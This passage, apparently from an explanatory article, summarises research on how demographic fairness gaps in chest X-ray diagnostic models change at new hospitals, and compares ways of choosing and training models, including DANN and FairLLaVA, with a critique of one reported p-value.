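Yang and colleagues tested a model trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset on the Boston images. On the Stanford data, it wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Weighting the Stanford data differently could not have revealed this in advance.

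Developers who can't test at the new hospital still have to choose a model. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing in 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and attribute. Picking the model with the smallest gap in the original data led to larger gaps elsewhere than picking the one whose internal representation revealed the least about patients' demographics. Of the training methods, DANN, which removes this information, had the smallest average gap at other hospitals. The paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the first comparison, but a rank test on 42 settings can't produce a value that small. The test must have treated repeated resamples of the same results as new data, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

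If the ranking holds for written reports, methods like FairLLaVA may keep gaps smaller at new hospitals than group weighting does, because they also remove demographic information. But Bhosale and colleagues trained and tested FairLLaVA separately on each collection, so they did not measure its gaps at a hospital outside its training data. Removing demographic information also carries a medical risk. Yang and colleagues note that some demographic characteristics directly affect disease, as sex does for breast cancer, and a model that ignores them could make worse predictions for the patients it is meant to help.
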